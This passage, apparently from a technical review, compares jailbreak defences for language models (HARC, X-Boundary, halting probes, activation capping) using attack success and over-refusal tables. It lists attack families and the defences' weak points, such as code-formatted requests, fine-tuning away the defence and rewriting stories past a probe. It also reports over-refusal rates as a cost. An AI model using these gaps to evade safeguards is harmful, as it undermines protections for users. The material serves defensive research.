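$$L_b = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

These are hinge losses, which fall to 0 once a value is on the right side of a threshold. Suppose the margin $m$ is 0.3 and a persona prompt has $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.4$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = -0.1$. The harmfulness part of the loss is 0 and the refusal part is 0.4, so training changes only the refusal signal. A harmless prompt has no loss if neither value is above 0.

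HARC applies the same losses to the answer, using the average representation of its first 32 tokens and separate directions for harmfulness and refusal there. This is meant to catch attacks whose harm is hidden in the prompt but visible in the answer. Two more loss terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its output probabilities on harmless requests close to the original model's.

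Chua and colleagues call this coupling. The loss raises the harmfulness and refusal signals on the same harmful examples, but no term makes one depend on the other, so the link has to emerge from training. The directions shift as the adapters change the model, so HARC recomputes them every 200 steps and blends them with the old ones. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much more closely aligned in the trained layers, and the DAN prompts had moved into the region occupied by plain harmful requests.

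The main comparison, however, does not include a success rate for DAN. Its closest test of role-play is DeepInception, the nested-story attack. The attack columns below show average harmfulness scores from 0 to 1, as in the earlier table from the same experiment. The mean also covers PAIR and PAP (which rewrites requests to be persuasive).

| Model | Training added | DeepInception | CodeAttack | Mean of four attacks | XSTest refusals |
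|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.245 | 0.350 | 0.430 | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Circuit breakers | 0.052 | 0.277 | 0.120 | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RepBend | 0.000 | 0.295 | 0.078 | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.092 | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC and DPO | 0.000 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 10.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 0.637 | 0.417 | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Circuit breakers | 0.647 | 0.392 | 0.509 | 5.7% |
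| Qwen-2.5-7B | RepBend | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 100.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.133 | 2.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC and DPO | 0.230 | 0.190 | 0.260 | 5.7% |

HARC reduced the mean score by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. Because these factors compare mean scores, the number of successful attacks may have fallen by a different factor.

HARC's lead over circuit breakers is small on Llama (0.092 compared with 0.120) and large on Qwen, where Chua and colleagues had trouble getting circuit breakers to work. A better test of the coupling loss is to compare HARC with refusal fine-tuning on the same data, with an added term that protects harmless behavior. On Llama, that baseline had a PAIR score of 0.180 and refused 6.5% of XSTest, while HARC scored 0.060 and refused 3.5%. Since HARC also refused less, extra caution alone doesn't explain its better PAIR score.

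The XSTest results may make HARC look somewhat better than it is. On CoCoNot, another test of harmless requests, HARC raised Llama's refusal rate slightly, from 7.4% to 8.1%, but lowered Qwen's from 9.4% to 4.2%. Capability hardly changed on either model.

CodeAttack remained fairly effective against HARC. A simple explanation is that HARC's harmful training prompts came from Zou and colleagues' plain requests, so training included no harmful requests written as code. HARC could fail on a story full of invented terms for the same reason. Chua and colleagues instead explain that CodeAttack's prompts are nearly orthogonal to both directions, so the coupling loss receives almost no gradient from them. This can't be right as it stands, because the gradient of a cosine is largest when the two vectors are orthogonal. Their suggestion to include such attacks when computing the directions would help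 with either problem.

HARC also worked on larger models. On Llama-3.1-70B, the scores for PAIR, PAP and DeepInception were below 0.01, and CodeAttack's fell from 0.688 to 0.242. But anyone with the weights can undo HARC by fine-tuning the model on about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues didn't test attackers who know how HARC works, and the main comparison doesn't include Crescendo or any other attack that builds up gradually.

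### X-Boundary and training on multi-turn data

RR does worst against gradual attacks, and the most direct remedy is to train on them. The earlier results from Lu and colleagues showed that adding answers from multi-turn attacks to the breaker set makes a circuit breaker much more robust but also makes it refuse many harmless questions. Their method, X-Boundary, tries to keep that robustness without the extra refusals.

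Lu and colleagues focus on boundary-safe requests, which are harmless but have representations close to harmful ones. One example is a question about how methamphetamine damages the body. X-Boundary keeps RR's two losses and adds a third to separate such requests from harmful ones:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{ref}}),\, h_{\text{orig}}(x_{\text{b}}))\big),$$

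where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is a harmful request with a refusal and $x_{\text{b}}$ is a boundary-safe request with a helpful answer.

Lu and colleagues separate refusals from harmless answers, even though the aim is to separate harmful text, because they expect most harmful representations to end up near the refusals during training. Moving the refusals away from harmless answers should therefore move the harmful text as well. However, the retain set also contains the refusals, and its loss keeps their representations where they started. If a refusal and a boundary-safe answer started with a cosine similarity of 0.5, training could not satisfy both the separation loss and the retain loss, and the result would depend on their weights.

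The table compares X-Boundary with circuit breakers trained on the same multi-turn attacks. PHTest, like OR-Bench, measures refusals of harmless requests.

| Model | Training | ActorAttack ASR | RedQueen ASR | Crescendo ASR | OR-Bench refusals | PHTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 58.5% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% |
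| Llama-3-8B | X-Boundary | 16.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 76.0% | 39.5% | 62.0% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Circuit breakers | 15.5% | 5.5% | 12.0% | 34.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | X-Boundary | 17.5% | 7.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 70.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 4.3% | 13.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Circuit breakers | 15.0% | 11.5% | 12.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
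| Mistral-7B | X-Boundary | 16.0% | 13.5% | 14.0% | 10.3% | 26.3% |

The two methods protect about equally well, so the multi-turn training data provides most of the robustness. X-Boundary's advantage is lower over-refusal, but much of that also comes from data. Boundary-safe examples alone lowered the Llama-3 circuit breaker's OR-Bench refusal rate to 11.7%, and adding the separation loss lowered it to 8.0%.

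The separation loss seems more important on Mistral, where RedQueen's success rate was 30.0% with boundary-safe examples alone and 13.5% with the loss added. The loss may prevent the harmless examples from weakening the defense against attacks that resemble them. That would be useful for role-play, where a retain set full of harmless crime stories could weaken a circuit breaker in the same way. An engineer could use harmless scenes as the boundary-safe examples and the same scenes with dangerous content as the harmful ones, though Lu and colleagues didn't try this.

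X-Boundary and multi-turn training narrow the gap but don't close it. ActorAttack still succeeds about one time in six, even though the training conversations came from it. Crescendo is a fairer test because the training data didn't include it, and it succeeds 10% to 16% of the time. The trained models also still refuse PHTest prompts about twice as often as the original models, or more. All these attacks are automated. Skilled people defeated RR far more often than automated attacks did, and Lu and colleagues don't report a comparable test of X-Boundary.

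### Probes that halt generation

Without changing the model's weights, a probe can stop a reply when it detects harm, so the user gets a clear message instead of gibberish.

Zou and colleagues compared such probes with RR in their 2024 paper. They trained classifiers to tell the breaker set from the retain set using each answer token's representation, taken from layer 16 of Mistral and the final layer of Llama-3. One classifier was linear, and the other was a small neural network (an MLP) with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. If the classifier flagged any token as harmful, the system stopped the reply and replaced it with a refusal.

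A low enough threshold would block everything, so they chose one that made the probe refuse about as many harmless WildChat requests as the RR model did. The refusal rate was 6.2% on Llama-3, while on Mistral it was 3.6% for the probes and 3.4% for RR. The table gives the attack success rates, and the average covers plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, TAP-T, GCG and optimized input vectors.

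| Model | Test | No added defense | Linear probe | MLP probe | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Plain requests | 12.4% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3 | Human-written jailbreaks | 8.3% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3 | Average | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | Plain requests | 57.8% | 16.6% | 12.5% | 4.9% |
| Mistral | Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 7.4% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Mistral | Average | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |

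RR has the lower average attack success rate on both models, but the MLP probe comes close without changing the model. On Mistral, the probe did slightly better than RR against human-written jailbreaks, the closest category here to persona attacks. Much of RR's advantage comes from plain requests, which don't depend on a role-play frame. Ordinary refusal training could reduce their success rate further.

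Zou and colleagues tested the probe against weaker attackers than a deployer may face. They acknowledge that their attackers didn't know about the probe and didn't optimize against it. GCG and the input-vector attack searched for ways to make the model comply, but not for representations that the probe would classify as harmless. An attacker with the weights could search for both, or remove the probe. An attacker with only chat access can't do either directly, but can keep rewriting a story until a reply gets past the probe.

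Long conversations are probably a problem too. Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifiers, trained on the same two datasets, labeled less of a harmful answer as harmful when it followed a Crescendo conversation, even in the original Llama-3. A halting probe trained only on single-turn text would therefore miss some of the answers that RR misses.

Fiction creates a further difficulty because one flagged token stops the whole reply. Suppose a probe wrongly stops 4% of harmless 400-token replies. If its errors on different tokens were independent, it would stop

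$$1 - 0.96^{5} \approx 18\%$$

of harmless 2,000-token chapters, which are five times as long. Real errors cluster around particular passages, so the true increase would be smaller, but a threshold chosen on short chats could still interrupt a lot of long stories. Requiring several flagged tokens in a row would reduce this, at the cost of letting a little more harmful text through before the probe stops the reply.

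A deployer can set the threshold separately for a children's tutor and a crime-writing tool without retraining either model, which is a practical advantage over RR. Zou and colleagues also suggest using probes and RR together. The combination would help most if the two missed different attacks, but training them on the same data could make them miss the same ones.

### Limiting how far the model moves from its usual persona

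Activation capping also edits the model while it runs, but it limits changes of persona instead of detecting harm. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and tricksters. They recorded the average representation for each role and for the models' normal behavior. The Assistant Axis is the average for normal behavior minus the average for the roles the models played fully. A representation with a high value along this axis resembles that of the model's usual helpful assistant.

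The method sets a minimum value $\tau$ along the axis. For a representation $h$ and an axis $v$ of length 1, it replaces $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0).$$

For example, let $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 2$. The representation (0.5, 3) has a value of 0.5 along the axis, which is 1.5 below the minimum, so the edit moves it to (2, 3). The representation (4, 3) stays where it is. The edit never changes the rest of the representation, so the model keeps most of the information about the topic and wording.

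Lu, Gallagher and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-play data, which is close to the average for the normal assistant. They applied the cap at every token in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

Unlike most of the other papers, this one tests persona jailbreaks specifically. It uses 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question from an existing dataset that covers 44 categories of harm. The three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without the personas, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with them. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence.

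A 60% cut is useful, but from starting rates in that range, about 26% to 35% of the attacks would still succeed. The result is probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on the same kinds of test.

The method can't distinguish good characters from bad ones. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon role leads to more harmful answers. A cap strong enough to limit the demon role will therefore limit the angel role too. Across roles, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers to a later question.

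This is a serious drawback for a product built around fictional characters, and the four capability tests don't measure it. In a related experiment, pushing the models away from the assistant persona made them more willing to inhabit a role fully, so holding them near that persona probably makes characters flatter. Ordinary writing help may suffer less, because conversations about writing stayed mostly within the assistant's normal range, though requests for a particular authorial voice caused some drift.

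The cap may also miss role-play in professional settings, which Chowdhury and colleagues' frames use. Analysts, researchers and consultants lie near the assistant's end of the axis, so a model playing a security analyst might never fall below $\tau$, and the cap would then do nothing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found that models near the assistant's end very rarely gave harmful answers, but their test asked the harmful question directly after an unrelated exchange in the role, without the scenario and output instructions that made Chowdhury and colleagues' frames effective.

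The cap would probably work best against theatrical personas in a product that doesn't need them, such as a banking assistant. When the team steered models toward the assistant, a related but less selective edit, the models usually still answered and redirected the question instead of refusing. For example, when Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt a business, it suggested sabotage before steering and a boycott after.

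### When each method is preferable

The choice depends partly on who holds the weights. A company that hosts its own model can use probes or capping and adjust them later. If it publishes the weights, users can leave them out, so the defense has to be in the model itself. Even then, further training on harmful text can remove the defense, as Yousefpour and colleagues found with RepBend and Chua and colleagues with HARC.

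The table gives the closest evidence on role-play for each method. The scores in the third column come from different requests, attacks and judges, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The fourth column gives the only fair comparison for each method.

| Method | Preferable when | Closest result on role-play | Comparable only with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | A quick, widely tested method is enough | Human-written jailbreaks: 0.0% on Llama-3, 6.8% on Mistral | The MLP probe below, from the same experiment | Gibberish, and refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous |
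| RepBend | Attackers can use more than a chat window and there is time to tune | DAN prompts: 0.75% on Llama-3, 0.50% on Mistral | Breakers tested by Yousefpour and colleagues: 0.25% to 0.56% and 1.56% to 4.69% | Can refuse nearly everything if badly tuned |
| Triplet loss | Optimized attacks on public weights are the main concern | None | No other row | Up to 12 hours of training for the adversarial version; over-refusal unmeasured |
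| HARC | The frame leaves the harmful request visible and users should get normal refusals | DeepInception: 0.010 on both models (average score, not an ASR) | Breakers tested by Chua and colleagues: 0.052 on Llama, 0.647 on Qwen | Weak against requests in code; easy to undo with the weights |
| X-Boundary | Users have long conversations and ask sensitive but harmless questions | ActorAttack: 16.5% on Llama-3 | Breaker trained on the same attacks by Lu and colleagues: 16.5% | Needs multi-turn data; still raises some refusal rates |
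| MLP probe | The deployer hosts the model and wants an adjustable threshold | Human-written jailbreaks: 0.8% on Llama-3, 5.2% on Mistral | RR above, from the same experiment | Untested against attackers who target the probe; may interrupt long stories |
| Activation capping | The product never needs to play a character | Persona jailbreaks: nearly 60% fewer harmful answers (relative reduction, not an ASR) | No other row | Probably weakens harmless characters; may miss professional personas |
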